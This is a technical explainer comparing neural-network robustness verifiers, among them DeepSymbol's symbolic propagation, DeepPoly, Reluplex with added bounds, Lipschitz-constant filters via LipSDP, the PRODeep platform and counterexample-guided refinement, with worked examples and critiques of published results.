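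Small percentages on deep networks can still leave very wide ranges, because the ranges from plain boxes grow enormously with depth. In the preprint's example, with the same image and δ = 0.6, plain boxes put the 9 × 200 network's score for the digit 7 between −206,814 and 231,106. Symbolic propagation puts it between −70,992 and 79,330, which is about a third of the width but equally useless for a proof. Symbolic propagation also left much room for improvement on the 6 × 100 network, where it gave a range from −386 to 366 and Planet gave one from −14.5 to −1.4.

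The results were weakest on CNN1, where boxes with symbolic propagation did hardly better than plain zonotopes. At δ = 0.6 in the preprint's example they did worse, with a range of [−254.3, 213.4] against the zonotopes' [−205.8, 167.0]. CNN1 has max-pooling layers, where boxes lose information that zonotopes keep. Zonotopes with symbolic propagation reached 7.6% on this network but took more time.

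On CNN2, both kinds of zonotope ran out of memory, with or without symbolic propagation. Boxes took about 29 hours with symbolic propagation and about 11 without it. These times are apparently totals for all six tolerances, because a single run had to stop after eight hours. Planet also timed out, so the 1.1% on the largest network can be compared only with plain boxes.

### What the bounds proved

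Tighter ranges matter if they turn an "unknown" into a proof. Li and colleagues assess this on one image, number 2090 in the training set, by reporting the largest of the six tolerances that each method could verify.

Boxes with symbolic propagation reached 0.6, the top of the scale, on the 3 × 20, 3 × 50 and 3 × 100 networks. Zonotopes reached 0.5 on the first and 0.3 on the other two. On the 6 × 100 network, boxes with symbolic propagation reached 0.4, compared with 0.2 for zonotopes and 0.6 for Planet. On the 9 × 200 network, boxes with symbolic propagation reached 0.3 and zonotopes verified nothing. On CNN2, symbolic propagation reached 0.3, while plain boxes verified nothing. On CNN1, boxes with symbolic propagation reached only 0.2, the same as plain zonotopes. These results come from one image, so they are weak evidence, and Li and colleagues don't give the share of a test set that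 each method could prove.

The best case for using symbolic propagation instead of Planet is the 6 × 200 network, where both verified δ = 0.3, Planet in 15,823 seconds and symbolic propagation in 323. The extra time symbolic propagation took over plain boxes grew with network size, from 16% on the smallest network to nearly six times on the 9 × 200 network. Even there, it took 643 seconds, against more than 1,600 for the zonotopes.

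A neuron is decided if an analysis can show that it is definitely activated or definitely deactivated, and the counts of decided neurons help to explain these results. On the 9 × 200 network with a different image, zonotopes decided 770 of the 1,800 neurons at δ = 0.1, and symbolic propagation decided 1,773. The counts fell to 350 and 741 at δ = 0.4, and to 200 and 263 at δ = 0.6. This matches Li and colleagues' expectation that the method weakens as the region grows.

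Many of those neurons are uncertain only because the bounds are loose. On the 6 × 200 network at δ = 0.6, symbolic propagation decided 250 of 1,200 neurons and Planet decided 772, so more than half of the neurons that symbolic propagation left uncertain never change sign on the region.

In the journal version, Yang, Li and colleagues also used binary search to find the largest ordinary L-infinity ball that symbolic propagation could verify around each of three inputs. The radii were 0.018 to 0.037 on the 3 × 20 network and 0.004 to 0.008 on the 9 × 200 network, far below the 0.6 and 0.3 for the brightening region on the same networks.

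They compared these radii with those from a method that takes less computation and is based on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. Symbolic propagation verified larger radii in all six cases, from about 10% larger to more than three times as large. The Lipschitz method has an advantage when there are many inputs to check. Computing the constant for the 9 × 200 network took 608 seconds, but each input then needs only simple arithmetic.

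### Other ways to gain precision

AI² uses a bounded powerset domain, which lets it keep several abstract elements, up to a fixed limit. At an uncertain neuron, it can keep the positive and negative cases separate, but it has to merge elements once it reaches the limit.

Li and colleagues added powersets of up to 32 elements to AI2-r and compared them with symbolic propagation on a single element. On the 3 × 20 network, powersets of boxes reduced the bound proportion only to 89.7%. Powersets of zonotopes reduced it to 20.7% with Apron and 15.9% with ELINA, and symbolic propagation reduced it to 9.7%. On the 6 × 100 network, the best powerset result was 17.9%, compared with 3.3% for symbolic propagation. The Apron powersets ran out of memory on the two largest fully connected networks, and the ELINA powersets exceeded the one-hour limit on the 9 × 200 network. According to Li and colleagues,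 powersets take around 32 times as much time and memory as the underlying domains.

The number of pieces needed explains much of the result. Each uncertain neuron can double that number, so 32 pieces are enough to separate the cases of five neurons. On the 3 × 20 network, zonotopes left 22 of the 60 neurons uncertain for one image at δ = 0.6. A longer list of pieces would do better, but the computation grows in proportion to its length.

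These baselines are all general-purpose domains, although two specialised ones, DeepZ and DeepPoly, already existed. Li and colleagues cite both and describe DeepPoly as more precise and more efficient than zonotopes, but they ran neither. The experiments therefore can't show whether DeepSymbol was competitive with the best incomplete verifiers of 2019. Yang and colleagues reprinted the same tables two years later without adding DeepZ or DeepPoly.

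### Bounds for Reluplex

Li and colleagues also used symbolic propagation to help Reluplex, an exact solver. If DeepSymbol has already shown that a neuron is definitely activated, Reluplex doesn't have to split it. In exact arithmetic this can't change the answer, because the bounds rule out only cases that never occur.

The test used one ACAS Xu network and the five inputs on which Reluplex's developers had tested local robustness, each with five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Here δ is an ordinary radius around the input. DeepSymbol, using boxes, computed the bounds for each query in less than a second. The table gives totals over the five radii for each input.

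| Input | Reluplex alone (seconds) | With DeepSymbol's bounds (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 879 | 368 | 2.4 |
| Point 2 | 8,451 | 412 | 20.5 |
| Point 3 | 1,615 | 115 | 14.0 |
| Point 4 | 1,831 | 483 | 3.8 |
| Point 5 | 20,216 | 3,698 | 5.5 |
| Total | 32,992 | 5,076 | 6.5 |

The total time fell from about nine hours to less than an hour and a half, which Li and colleagues report as a speedup of 549%. Point 5 accounts for 61% of the original total, and its query with radius 0.1 alone accounts for 43% of that total. The overall ratio therefore reflects Point 5 more than a typical query. The other four points together ran about nine times as fast, so including Point 5 lowers the overall speedup.

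The gain is almost entirely in proofs. In 19 of the 25 queries, both runs concluded that the ball contains no adversarial example, and the bounds reduced the running time every time. In five others, both runs found an adversarial example. The bounds sped up one of these, made no difference to two, and slowed two down, from 39 to 45 seconds and from 5 to 7. This fits the mechanism, because a proof has to rule out every case, while a search can stop at the first counterexample.

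The two runs disagreed on the remaining query, Point 4 with radius 0.05. Reluplex alone reported an adversarial example after 1,236 seconds, while Reluplex with DeepSymbol's bounds reported after 442 seconds that none exists. Li and colleagues suggest floating-point error as a possible cause but don't say which run was wrong. The results at the other radii don't show this either, because both runs found adversarial examples at 0.075 and none at 0.025.

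Either Reluplex alone raised a false alarm or the second run produced a false proof, which is a much more serious failure for a verifier. Rounding inside Reluplex could have caused a false proof, and so could a DeepSymbol bound that rounding had made slightly too tight. Running the network on the adversarial example would show whether the answer changes, but Li and colleagues report no such check.

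## How do its bounds compare with those of DeepPoly?

Li and colleagues did not run DeepPoly, but its rules are simple enough to apply by hand to the small networks in their paper. DeepPoly is an abstract domain made for neural networks, and the verifier that uses it has the same name. Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented it in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), nine months before DeepSymbol appeared.

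### Two linear bounds per neuron

DeepPoly treats each neuron as two variables, its value before the ReLU and its value after. For each variable it stores two numbers l and u that enclose its range, along with a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound that may use only variables from earlier in the network. A network with n variables therefore needs at most 2n linear constraints, whereas general polyhedra can need exponentially many.

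Affine steps cost no precision, because both expressions are the weighted sum itself. Definitely activated and definitely deactivated neurons are exact too. At an uncertain neuron with input x in [l, u], DeepPoly uses the bounds

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so no straight line can lie lower and still stay above the graph at both ends. The lower line, λx, is valid for any λ between 0 and 1 because λx is at most 0 when x is negative and at most x when x is positive.

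The triangle from the first section uses two lower lines, 0 and x, but DeepPoly keeps only one of them. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping both would make the number of constraints grow exponentially. A sum of p such neurons with positive weights would have 2^p possible lower bounds, one for each way of choosing a lower line for every neuron.

DeepPoly picks λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 for λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for λ = 1, so it chooses λ = 0 if u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise. In the refinement paper, Yang and colleagues call these two choices abstraction modes. Values between 0 and 1 would not reduce the area, because for a general λ it is −lu/2 + λl²/2 + (1 − λ)u²/2, which is linear in λ and so has its minimum at λ = 0 or λ = 1.

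For the uncertain neuron in the earlier example, with l = −1 and u = 1.5, DeepPoly's area is 1.875 for λ = 0 and 1.25 for λ = 1, so it takes λ = 1. DeepZ's parallelogram has an area of 1.5 and DeepSymbol's rectangle has an area of 3.75. DeepPoly's area is smaller than DeepZ's except when l = −u, when they are equal.

### Back-substitution

DeepPoly turns these expressions into numbers by working backwards through the network. For the lower bound of a sum, it replaces each variable that has a positive coefficient with its lower expression, and each variable that has a negative coefficient with its upper expression. It then collects terms and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left. For an upper bound, it swaps the two kinds of expression.

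Singh and colleagues illustrate this on a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer computes g₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and g₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both neurons have inputs in [−2, 2], so their upper lines are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Each output is at most 2, so adding the two limits would bound g₁ + g₂ by 4. Adding the lines cancels x₂ and gives x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

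The second hidden layer applies a ReLU to g₁ + g₂ and to g₁ − g₂. The network then has two outputs:

- o₁ = ReLU(g₁ + g₂) + ReLU(g₁ − g₂) + 1
- o₂ = ReLU(g₁ − g₂)

The task is to prove that o₁ is always larger than o₂. DeepPoly gives o₁ the range [1, 5.5] and o₂ the range [0, 2], which overlap, so comparing them doesn't prove this. When the analysis treats o₁ − o₂ as one more neuron and substitutes backwards, the shared term cancels and the difference has the range [1, 4]. The difference is therefore always positive, which proves that o₁ is larger.

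Symbolic propagation cancels the same term. It represents g₁ and g₂ by new variables in [0, 2], so the difference is their sum plus 1, which gives the range [1, 5]. Its lower bound is as good as DeepPoly's, but its upper bound is looser because the new variables no longer depend on x₁ and x₂. The true range is [1, 3].

DeepPoly takes on the order of n²L operations to compute the bounds of one neuron, where n is the size of the largest layer and L is the number of layers. Symbolic propagation has the same worst case, because each neuron's expression combines up to n earlier expressions, each with up to about nL terms. DeepSymbol writes each neuron in terms of free variables once and reuses the result, while DeepPoly stores short expressions in the previous layer's variables and repeats the substitution for every neuron. Singh and colleagues point out that a user can trade precision for speed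 by stopping the substitution early or doing it in full for only some neurons.

DeepPoly also accounts for rounding errors, which Li and colleagues do not describe doing for DeepSymbol. It represents each coefficient as a small interval with its ends rounded outwards. If that interval contains 0, it does not determine which of the variable's two expressions to use, so DeepPoly uses the numbers l and u instead.

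### The two-input network

Li and colleagues explain symbolic propagation with a network that computes ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x − y). For x in [4, 6] and y in [4.5, 5], symbolic propagation gives the output the range [20, 27], while the true range is [21.5, 26]. Neither Li's group nor DeepPoly's published DeepPoly's result for this network, so the calculation here applies DeepPoly's rules by hand.

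1. The input of the first hidden neuron lies in [21.5, 27]. The neuron is definitely activated, and both of its expressions are 2x + 3y.
2. The input of the second hidden neuron, x − y, lies in [−1, 1.5]. The neuron is uncertain. Its upper line is 1.5(x − y + 1)/2.5 = 0.6(x − y) + 0.6.
3. Since 1.5 is greater than 1, DeepPoly picks λ = 1, so the neuron's lower line is x − y.
4. The output subtracts this neuron, so the output's lower bound uses the upper line: 2x + 3y − 0.6(x − y) − 0.6 = 1.4x + 3.6y − 0.6. The minimum, at x = 4 and y = 4.5, is 21.2.
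5. The output's upper bound uses the lower line: 2x + 3y − (x − y) = x + 4y. The maximum, at x = 6 and y = 5, is 26.

DeepPoly's range is therefore [21.2, 26], which is 4.8 wide, compared with 7 for symbolic propagation and 4.5 for the true range. If the other class had a constant score of 21, DeepPoly would prove that the first class always scores higher, but DeepSymbol would return "unknown".

The bounds differ only because symbolic propagation drops the uncertain neuron's link to x − y. At x = 4 and y = 4.5, where x − y is −0.5 and the neuron's true output is 0, symbolic propagation allows an output of up to 1.5, while DeepPoly's upper line allows at most 0.3. DeepPoly's lower bound is below the true minimum by the same 0.3. Its upper bound is exact because x − y is positive at x = 6 and y = 5, where the lower line coincides with the ReLU.

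The result also depends on the abstraction mode. With λ = 0, the lower line would be 0 and the output's upper bound would be 27, no better than symbolic propagation.

### Where symbolic propagation gives the tighter bound

DeepPoly's bounds can also be looser, as another hand calculation shows for a single neuron t = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1.5]. DeepPoly sets λ = 1, which gives x ≤ t ≤ 0.6x + 0.6, so its range for t is [−1, 1.5]. Symbolic propagation replaces t with a fresh variable in [0, 1.5], which is the exact range.

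Singh and colleagues explain why they do not set the lower number, l, to 0. DeepPoly requires the region between a variable's two lines to lie inside the box given by l and u, and its fast rules for later layers rely on this. With λ = 1, the region between the lines includes negative values, so l has to be −1.

Such a bound can make a proof fail. If a classifier scores one class t + 0.5 and the other a constant 0, symbolic propagation proves a margin of at least 0.5, whereas DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin is −0.5. The imprecision can also carry over to later layers, because DeepPoly would treat a second ReLU applied to t as uncertain even though t is never negative.

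Because DeepPoly chooses the mode by area, it can prove a property on one region and fail to prove it on a smaller region inside it. When x lies in [−1.5, 1.5], the two areas are equal, so DeepPoly takes λ = 0, gets the exact range [0, 1.5] for t, and proves the property. When the region shrinks to [−1, 1.5], DeepPoly switches to λ = 1 and the proof fails. The area measures only how well the lines fit one neuron, but the better lower line depends on how later layers use that neuron. The lower line enters the next layer's lower bound if the weight is positive and its upper bound if the weight is negative.

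At a given neuron, DeepPoly can do worse than symbolic propagation only when λ = 1. With λ = 0 and the same l and u, its region lies entirely inside DeepSymbol's rectangle. With λ = 1, part of the region extends below zero, as in the example, and the rest is exactly the triangle that Planet uses. A verifier could therefore run both analyses and keep the tighter bound each time. This is sound because both analyses are sound, but it takes the time of both.

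The table collects the examples, the last of which is a small robust network that Yang and colleagues use in the refinement paper to show DeepPoly failing. They published DeepPoly's lower bound of −0.5, and the other figures in that row follow from the rules.

| Quantity | True range | Symbolic propagation on boxes | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the two-input network, y in [4.5, 5] | [21.5, 26] | [20, 27] | [21.2, 26] |
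| t = ReLU(x), x in [−1, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | [−1, 1.5] |
| o₁ − o₂ in Singh and colleagues' network | [1, 3] | [1, 5] | [1, 4] |
| Margin in the refinement paper's example | [0.5, 4.5] | [−1.5, 4.5] | [−0.5, 4.5] |

In the journal paper, Yang and colleagues rank the domains for box-shaped input regions, from least to most precise, as boxes, Apron's zonotopes, ELINA's zonotopes, DeepPoly and polyhedra. They give no proof, and their experiments cover only boxes and zonotopes. The ranking does not hold for every network, because plain boxes give the exact range of t and DeepPoly does not.

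Their own max-pooling example, with two related inputs in [0, 4], is another exception. Zonotopes with symbolic propagation find the exact output range, [1, 4], while DeepPoly gives [0, 4]. When no input is certain to be the largest, DeepPoly bounds the maximum from below by the input with the highest lower bound, and from above by a constant, the highest upper bound. The ranking may still usually hold on large networks, but experiments would have to test that.

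### What the experiments measured

The journal paper contains no experiment with DeepPoly or with ERAN, the ETH Zurich tool that includes it. Yang and colleagues mention ERAN only as an example of a tool that cannot represent a Euclidean ball exactly.

Apart from the verified radii in the previous section, the paper's new measurements of local robustness cover only the Lipschitz method. Yang and colleagues tested it on 10,000 random MNIST images and six small networks, each with 20 or 50 hidden neurons and sigmoid or tanh activations instead of ReLU. Checking every image at twenty radii took 25 to 59 seconds per network, most of it for computing the Lipschitz constant. They suggest using the method to prove the easy cases quickly and leaving the rest to slower verifiers.

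They report that the method verified many cases, but the size of the radii is unclear because a caption gives them as 0.01 to 0.2, while the graph of the results shows 0.002 to 0.02. DeepPoly could have served as a baseline, since it has its own linear bounds for sigmoid and tanh, and Singh and colleagues had already tested it on networks of 3,010 neurons with these functions.

Their experiments used the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, excluding any the network misclassified. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers, they compared DeepPoly with AI², DeepZ and Fast-Lin, another verifier based on linear bounds, at six L-infinity radii from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepPoly proved the most properties and was the fastest. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same properties, and AI² proved far fewer and took longer. Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly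 was more precise than all three on all their benchmarks, including convolutional networks with up to 88,500 hidden neurons.

Singh and colleagues and Li and colleagues share a baseline: both ran AI² on ELINA's zonotopes, though Li and colleagues used their own version of AI² and also ran it on other domains. The two groups also tested networks of nearly the same shape, with about 600 neurons in six layers and about 1,800 in nine. DeepPoly and DeepSymbol both clearly beat the zonotopes, but this does not show which is better, because the groups used different trained networks and most of the DeepSymbol results are for the brightening region instead of an L-infinity ball.

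### Why the group built on DeepPoly

DeepSymbol's advantage was that it works on top of any domain, but adding it to DeepPoly would gain nothing at affine steps. DeepPoly already stores the exact weighted sum and substitutes it backwards, which also cancels shared terms.

By October 2020 the group had chosen DeepPoly as the base for its next method. In the refinement paper, Yang and colleagues call it the state-of-the-art abstract domain for verifying neural networks. They describe it as precise and very fast, but say it provides little insight when a proof fails. Singh and colleagues had their own form of refinement for image rotations. It divides the range of angles into equal parts and analyses each part separately, without using anything learned from a failed proof.

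DeepPoly's output is also convenient for refinement because it is a list of linear inequalities. A linear-programming solver can take these directly, together with the negation of the property, and look for tighter bounds on the inputs and the uncertain neurons. The same procedure could start from DeepSymbol's expressions, which are also linear, but they record only an interval for an uncertain neuron's output. DeepPoly's two lines relate that output to the neuron's input, so a solver that narrows the bounds on one can then narrow the bounds on the other.

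## What is PRODeep, and which methods does it combine?

PRODeep is the group's platform for running several kinds of verifier on the same problem. It has a modular architecture so that users can easily compare and combine different algorithms (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020). The group demonstrated it in November 2020 at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference. Five of the eight authors worked at the Institute of Software in Beijing, and the others in Guangzhou, at the University of Liverpool and at Saarland University in Germany.

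Comparing verifiers took a lot of work at the time because most had their own file formats. Reluplex reads networks in the NNET format, while Planet uses RLV, which also contains the property to be verified. Anyone who wanted to run both on the same network had to convert it, and a mistake in the conversion could look like a difference between the verifiers.

PRODeep includes constraint-based, abstraction-based and optimisation-based algorithms. Reluplex and Planet are constraint-based verifiers, while AI² and DeepSymbol are abstraction-based. According to Yang and colleagues, the platform contains DeepSymbol and AI2-r, the group's version of AI². Optimisation-based algorithms search for the worst case by minimising or maximising a quantity, such as the margin between two classes.

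Yang and colleagues also combine different kinds of methods in the journal paper. DeepSymbol's bounds reduce the number of cases an exact solver has to split, which made Reluplex 6.5 times as fast on the ACAS Xu queries. The same bounds can tighten a network's Lipschitz constant on a small region. A Lipschitz constant for the whole input space can settle the easy inputs in a large batch before DeepSymbol handles the rest.

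### The Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's outputs can change. A number L is valid for a network f if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length. Any number larger than a valid L is also valid, but it proves less.

A perturbation must close the gap between a classifier's highest and second-highest scores to change its answer. If the output vector moves by a distance d, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 · d. The answer is therefore constant within a Euclidean distance of (highest score − second-highest score)/(√2 · L) from the input, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Once L is known, computing this distance for a new input takes one run of the network and a division.

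The Lipschitz method handles Euclidean balls directly. Proving a property on the L-infinity ball of the same radius would also prove it on the Euclidean ball, but for a 784-pixel image the corners of the L-infinity ball are 28 times as far from the centre as the Euclidean ball's surface, so the property would have to hold for many inputs outside the Euclidean ball. The Lipschitz method also works for smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which Reluplex and Planet don't support.

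### Bounding the constant with a semidefinite program

Computing the smallest valid L exactly is hard, so Yang and colleagues compute an upper bound with LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. LipSDP solves a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear expression subject to vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every vector v, where M is a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns.

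A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, where φ applies the activation function to each neuron. If the input changes by p, the inputs to the hidden neurons change by q = W₀p, their outputs change by some vector s, and the network's output changes by W₁s.

1. The slope of the activation function lies between two numbers α and β, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU and tanh and 0 and 0.25 for sigmoid. For each neuron i, this gives (sᵢ − αqᵢ)(βqᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0.
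2. Multiply each of these inequalities by an unknown weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and add them. The sum Q is at least 0 for every change that the network can produce.
3. Find the smallest ρ for which some choice of weights makes ‖W₁s‖² − ρ‖p‖² + Q ≤ 0 for all vectors p and s. Since Q ≥ 0, it follows that ‖W₁s‖² ≤ ρ‖p‖², so √ρ is a valid L.

The condition in step 3 is the matrix condition of a semidefinite program. Using one weight per neuron makes the program large for big networks, so LipSDP also has a mode with one weight per layer, which takes less computation but gives looser bounds.

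A third mode, LipSDP-Network, adds a similar inequality for every pair of neurons, but that inequality can be false. For ReLU, it is (s₁ − s₂)((q₁ − q₂) − (s₁ − s₂)) ≥ 0. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and the other's from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1 (q₁ = q₂ = 1), but only the first output changes (s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0), so the left side is 1 · (0 − 1) = −1. A bound from this mode may therefore be too small. Yang and colleagues divided CNN1, the smaller of their two convolutional networks, into three pieces and used this mode for two of them.

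The table gives their results on the larger networks. The last column gives the value of the formula above for an input whose highest score is 10 above the next highest.

| Network | Weights | Bound on L | Time (seconds) | Euclidean radius for a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 200 | one per neuron | 241 | 608 | 0.029 |
| 7 × 1000 | one per layer | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 7 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 14 × 500 | one per layer | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 6 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
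| 14 × 500, in two parts | one per neuron | 5.0 × 10¹² | 262 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| CNN1, in three parts | mixed | 708 | 57 | 0.010 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the method is efficient on large networks. It is fast, but its bounds for the 7 × 1000 and 14 × 500 networks are too large to prove anything useful. Even a lead of 1,000 on the 7 × 1000 network would give a radius of about a millionth, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

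### The filter for batches

Computing the constant takes most of the filter's time, so the filter saves time overall only if the batch is large enough. For the 9 × 200 network, computing the constant took 608 seconds, nearly as long as the 643 seconds DeepSymbol took to analyze a single image. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much time the filter saves when DeepSymbol handles the remaining inputs.

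Their L-infinity radii are also doubtful. An L-infinity ball of radius r around an input with n coordinates fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius r√n, so the safe L-infinity radius is the Euclidean one divided by √n. The formula Yang and colleagues print gives a radius √(m/2) times as large, where m is the number of classes, or about 2.24 times as large for ten digits. The formula relies on an inequality that holds for some norms but not for L-infinity.

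A small example shows that the formula is unsound. A network with one input x has eight classes, two with the scores x and −x and six with a constant score of −100. At x = 1, the first class leads by 2, and L = √2. The formula gives a radius of 2, but the second class has the highest score as soon as x falls below 0. Without the six constant classes, which never have the highest score, the formula gives the correct radius of 1.

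If Yang and colleagues used this formula in their experiments, the proof covers only about 45% of each radius they report for the Lipschitz method. Symbolic propagation already verified larger radii in all six comparisons, and its lead would be larger still. The filter would also settle fewer inputs than their graph shows.

### Constants for a small region

The slope limits α and β in step 1 must hold for every input, but the slopes often vary much less on a small region. DeepSymbol computes the range of each neuron's input on the region, which determines the range of its slopes. The slope of tanh, for example, is 1 at 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides. A smaller β gives a smaller constant, which is valid only for pairs of inputs in that region.

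Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two outputs, tanh(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) and tanh(x₁ − x₂). Its bound for the whole input space is 2.303. On the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0), they use [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.1] as the ranges of the two tanh inputs and get a regional constant of 1.122. These ranges are too narrow, because x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 can change by 0.3 on this ball and x₁ − x₂ by 0.2. The correct ranges, [−1.3, −0.7] and [0.8, 1.2], raise the steepest slope from 0.487 to 0.635 and the constant to about 1.46, which is about a third below the global one.

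A smaller constant does not always prove a larger radius. At (1, 0) the two scores are −0.762 and 0.762, so the global constant gives a Euclidean radius of 0.47. (Yang and colleagues get 0.613 because they use −1.238 for the first score.) The true distance to the nearest change of class is 0.67. The regional constant would give a larger radius, but it is valid only on its region, so it can't prove more than 0.1. Proving more requires a larger region, which raises the constant.

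Yang and colleagues computed regional constants for three inputs on each of the six small networks, in balls of radius 0.001. All 18 were less than 1% below the global constant, and each took between 4.7 and 5.8 times as long to compute. They attribute the extra time to the positive lower slopes α, which give the matrix fewer zeros, and advise keeping α at 0.

One likely reason for the small gain is that the inequalities use a single α and β for all neurons. If just one neuron has an input near 0, its slope is close to the maximum and β hardly falls, however flat the others are. The worked example avoids this problem because it has only two neurons, both with inputs far from 0. Giving each neuron its own limits would be a natural remedy, but Yang and colleagues don't test it.

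### Global robustness

Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one input, while global robustness covers all pairs of nearby inputs in a region D. A network is (δ, ε)-globally robust in D if every score differs by less than ε between any two inputs in D that are at most δ apart in Euclidean distance.

This property limits how much the scores change but does not guarantee that the class stays the same. Two inputs on either side of a class boundary can satisfy it and still get different classes. But if one class leads by at least 2ε at some input, every input in D within a distance δ of that input gets the same class, because the leading score falls by less than ε and any other score rises by less than ε.

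A Lipschitz constant suits this property because it bounds how much the output can differ between any two inputs in the region, so the check doesn't need the two copies of the network that Reluplex requires. If the constant is L_D, no score can change by more than L_D · δ between inputs at most δ apart, so the network is (δ, ε)-globally robust if L_D · δ < ε. Yang and colleagues state a weaker condition, (1/√m) · L_D · δ < ε, which relies on the same false inequality as their L-infinity radii.

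Their only numerical result on global robustness is a calculation for the tanh example, with D = [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.1], δ = 0.04 and ε = 0.06. Their condition gives 0.032 with the regional constant, which proves the property, and 0.065 with the global constant, which does not. The safe condition with the corrected constant gives 1.46 × 0.04 = 0.058, just below ε, so the property still holds. A direct calculation confirms this, since the first score changes fastest, at a rate of at most √5 × 0.635 = 1.42, and so can change by at most 0.057.

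This network has two neurons and the region is a square 0.2 wide, so the example shows how the method works but not how well it scales. On the 9 × 200 network, a constant of 241 would mean that a score could differ by up to 2.4 between inputs 0.01 apart. How useful that guarantee is depends on how far the top score typically leads the next highest.

### Other platforms and the state of the code

ERAN, the verifier from ETH Zurich, also includes several methods, such as DeepZ and DeepPoly, but the lab that built it developed most of them. SOCRATES, which a group at Singapore Management University released in 2020, is designed for a broader range of problems. It has a common format for networks and a language for writing properties, so users can check properties other than robustness. Jun Sun, one of its developers, also co-authored the DeepSRGR paper. PRODeep concentrates on robustness but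 includes several families of algorithms.

A common platform can run every verifier on the same computer, with the same network, input region and time limit. It also reveals conflicting results, such as those from Reluplex with and without DeepSymbol's bounds.

PRODeep compares programs, and a program can be better or worse than the method it implements. AI2-r, for example, is a rewrite of AI², so its running times are weak evidence of the original's speed. The results also depend on which networks and regions the user chooses, since a method that does well on brightened digits may do poorly on L-infinity balls. PRODeep also can't correct rounding errors in the solvers it calls.

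In 2021, Yang and colleagues described PRODeep as open source and gave an address for it on the institute's website. They ran the Lipschitz experiments with the published LipSDP code and put the networks and results in a separate public copy of that code. There is no sign of a later release of PRODeep. Its first author, Renjue Li, has since worked on other tools, including *DeepPAC*, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof and is available under an open-source licence. Researchr's *Renjue Li* page also lists a 2025 conference paper on repairing networks.

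Later researchers took up the idea of a common interface in DNNV, a tool that runs other groups' verifiers. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of scientific software, a user supplies a network in ONNX, a widely used exchange format, and a property in DNNV's own language, then picks the verifier with a single option. DNNV can install ERAN, Planet, Reluplex and its successor Marabou, but not PRODeep.

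## How does refinement guided by a spurious region work?

When DeepPoly fails to prove robustness, DeepSRGR assumes that the ball contains a counterexample, computes where the counterexample would have to lie, and runs DeepPoly again on that smaller part, where the bounds are tighter. If no part is left that could contain a counterexample, the network is robust. The idea of using a failed proof to guide the next attempt comes from CEGAR.

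### CEGAR for programs

A model checker verifies a program or circuit by exploring all its states and the transitions between them. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so most industrial designs are too large to explore directly. Engineers used to design a smaller, abstract model by hand instead. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) automated this with a four-step loop.

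1. Abstract: sort the states into groups and build a model with one state per group. The model can move from one group to another if any member of the first can move to any member of the second. It therefore has every behaviour of the real system, and usually some extra ones.
2. Check: run the model checker on the small model. If a property holds on every run of the small model, it holds on every run of the real system.
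3. Test: if the property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a run that violates it. If the real system can follow the same run, report the error and stop.
4. Refine: if it cannot, the counterexample is spurious. Split a group so that this run disappears, and go back to step 2.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate a spurious counterexample with a traffic light that changes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to verify is that the light always eventually turns red again. The abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green can change to yellow, "go" has a transition to itself, so the abstract light can stay in "go" forever. The real light can't do this, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the counterexample.

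A larger system has many groups that could be split. Clarke and colleagues find the shortest opening part of the false run that no real run matches, and split the last group in it. Finding the split that keeps the model smallest is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that gives a reasonably small model. With this technique, they found a subtle error after three refinements in a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which their model checker could not handle before.

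For a large class of properties, the loop always ends with a proof or a real counterexample, because a system with finitely many states allows only finitely many splits.

### Earlier uses on neural networks

Yang and colleagues date the first work on verifying neural networks to 2010, and that work already used refinement. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella approximated a network with three hidden neurons that predicts a robot arm's position from its six joint angles, and used a solver to check that the predictions stay in a safe range. When the solver returned a spurious counterexample, they made the approximation finer and tried again. According to decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog post on their paper, they called the method counterexample-triggered instead of counterexample-guided because the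 refinement did not depend on which counterexample the solver found. They also added the spurious counterexamples to the training data, which kept the network's outputs closer to the safe range.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use the counterexample to guide refinement. They phrase the property so that the network has a single output that must never exceed a constant, then build a smaller network whose output is at least as large on every input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds the constant, the original's doesn't either.

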